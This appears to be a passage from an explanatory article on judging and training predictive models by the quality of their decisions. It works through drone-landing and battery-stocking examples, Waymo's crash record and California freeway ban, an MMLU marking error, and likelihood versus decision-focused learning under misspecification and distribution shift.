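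Operators can also learn more from each landing by recording how far the drone was from the centre of the pad. Suppose the pad extends 1 m to either side, and 50 landings have an average offset of zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If offsets follow a normal distribution, the drone will miss the pad on about 0.09% of landings. But with only 50 landings, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.37 m, so the estimated failure rate ranges from under 0.01% to about 0.7%. The estimate also excludes other kinds of failure, such as flying to the wrong pad.

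### A good average and a closed freeway

The robotaxi company Waymo has far more outcomes to count than any drone operator. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The company put the difference at 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those two figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

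An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, with 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

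In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. After the ban, the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

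The crash record and the freeway ban are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 mile in 100,000 involves a freeway closure, or 2,700 miles out of 270 million. Waymo's overall rate is about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. If the rate in closures were 100 times as high, closures would add an average of 0.2 crashes to the record. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anything adds nothing to the count.

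Averaging causes this problem, and a generic measure can have it too. If closures make up 1 image in 100,000, a detector could fail on all of them with hardly any effect on its average log loss. But engineers can collect a thousand images of closures and score the detector on those separately, without sending a car into one. Similarly, when measuring outcomes, they can count less serious events, such as every entry into a closed lane, and report results for each condition. Both remedies work only for conditions that someone has thought to separate out.

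### When the utility is wrong

A measure based on outcomes also depends on someone describing the outcomes correctly. Suppose the first user's engineers enter the loss from landing on an obstructed pad as 7/3 instead of 9. A model that predicts the true probability of 0.88 now makes the drone land, with a real expected utility of −0.20. The user is worse off even though the prediction is correct. The score can't reveal the error because it uses the same wrong number, which gives the landing an expected utility of 0.60 and zero regret.

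When Nikolić and colleagues tested Qwen3.6 on the MMLU exam, the instructions were to give only the letter of each answer, but the model often began to explain its reasoning. The marking software found no valid letter in these responses and counted them as wrong. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model could generally answer these questions correctly.

The mistake could have misled anyone who used MMLU to choose a compressed version. Versions farther from the original tended to score lower on every other benchmark but higher on MMLU, where the rank correlation between KL and score was +0.39. In a second group of models without the problem, the correlation was −0.89. The researchers left Qwen's MMLU results out of its average score.

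Whether the marking was wrong depends on the use. If a program can read only a single letter, a correct explanation in the wrong format is a failure, and the score measured that accurately, but the score was badly wrong as a measure of what the model knows.

Simple rules can also misjudge how serious an error is. Li and Yang criticise an earlier driving score that divides an error's weight by the cube of the object's distance from the car. Under that rule, an error about an object 10 metres away counts 27 times as much as the same error at 30 metres, whether the object is ahead or behind. But for a fast car that needs 30 metres to stop, the more distant object may matter more. Generic scores don't state a utility, but they also have built-in weights. KL, for example, gives the most weight to decisions that require near-certainty.

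### Fit the probabilities or the decision?

Engineers face the same choice when they train a model, because training searches for the parameters with the best average score. Fitting to likelihood chooses the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which is the same as minimising log loss. With enough data, it finds the model in the chosen family with the lowest KL from the truth. Decision-focused learning instead chooses the parameters whose decisions would have had the best results on the recorded data.

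In 2017, Donti and colleagues published a way to calculate how a small change in a model's parameters affects the loss from the final decision, which makes this kind of training practical. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues described a related problem, which they called objective mismatch, in robots that learn to predict the results of their actions and then plan with those predictions. Training improves the likelihood of the predictions, but this doesn't necessarily improve the plans, which are what the user cares about.

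A depot that stocks spare drone batteries shows when each approach has the advantage. Each battery it is short costs 9, and each one left over costs 1. Daily demand averages 100, and the best stock is the 90th percentile of that demand. Engineers assume demand follows an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is its mean.

Likelihood fitting averages past demand and multiplies by 2.30 to get the 90th percentile. Decision-based fitting selects the stock level that would have cost least on past days, which is the 90th percentile of the recorded demand.

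If demand really is exponential, both methods would reach the right stock of 230 with enough data. After 100 days of records, the typical error is about 23 batteries with likelihood fitting and 30 with decision-based fitting. Regret grows roughly with the square of the error, so decision-based fitting has about 1.7 times as much. Likelihood fitting is more accurate because it uses every day's demand to estimate the average, while decision-based fitting estimates the 90th percentile, which depends mostly on the busiest days.

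Now suppose that demand is spread evenly between 0 and 200. Its average is still 100, so likelihood fitting still gives a stock of about 230, which is more than the depot can ever use and costs 130 a day. Decision-based fitting gives a stock of about 180, which costs 90 a day. More data will not close this gap, because no exponential distribution matches the true demand.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of smooth problems with plenty of data. If the model family contains the true distribution, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n for both methods, where n is the number of records, and likelihood fitting is no more likely than decision-based fitting to exceed any given amount of regret. The proof uses the fact that likelihood fitting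 gives the most precise parameter estimates possible in large samples. If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, regret may never reach zero, and it settles at a level at least as high with likelihood fitting as with decision-based fitting.

Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so a result that reverses as soon as the model family excludes the true distribution is hard to apply. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore consider how wrong the model is. They find that decision-based fitting is less likely than likelihood fitting to produce large regret when the model is sufficiently wrong, but that likelihood fitting can be safer when the model is nearly right.

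The amount of data matters too. Suppose demand is close to exponential, but the exponential formula overestimates the best stock by 10 batteries. The average squared error of each method is then roughly as follows.

| Days of records | Likelihood fitting | Decision-based fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 530 + 100 = 630 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 53 + 100 = 153 | 90 |

The 100 in the middle column is the square of the 10-battery bias, which stays the same as random error shrinks. The slightly wrong model is still worth using with 100 days of records, but not with 1,000. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) analyses this trade-off for models that are nearly right, and also identifies kinds of model error that don't affect the decision.

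### When conditions change after training

These theorems assume that the training records and future data come from the same distribution. If the distribution shifts, decision-focused learning has an extra weakness, because the old decisions may not determine the model's parameters.

Suppose a drone's model predicts that a pad is obstructed with probability θ times the haze level. The training flights are split equally between haze levels 1 and 2, where the true probabilities are 2% and 12%. No value of θ matches both probabilities. The first user should abort when the probability of obstruction is above 10%, so the right policy is to land at level 1 and abort at level 2. Any θ between 0.05 and 0.10 produces this policy, so all of these values are equally good under decision-based training.

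The drone then goes to the second user, who lands it when the chance of an obstruction is below 30%. The haze there is at level 4, and the true probability is 22%, so the drone should land.

| Fit | θ | Average KL in training | First user's average regret in training | Prediction at level 4 | Second user's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 19% | 0 |
| Decision-based | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0 | 24% | 0 |
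| Decision-based | 0.09 | 0.028 | 0 | 36% | 0.27 |

Likelihood fitting predicts 9.4% in level 2, so the first user's drone lands when it should abort. Decision-based fitting works perfectly for the first user, but with θ at 0.09, the second user's drone aborts when it should land. The KL in training is some warning of this, since it is four times as high for the decision-based fit as for the likelihood fit.

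Likelihood fitting can also fail under a shift, because its result depends on the mix of weather in the training data. If every training flight had been in level 2, it would have given a θ of 0.06, which would have worked well for both users.

Engineers can combine the two methods by taking the values of θ that give the best decisions and choosing the one with the highest likelihood. Here that value is just above 0.05, which predicts about 20% at level 4 and leads the second user to land. It also predicts barely more than 10% at level 2, so a small error in estimating θ could make the first user's drone land there again.
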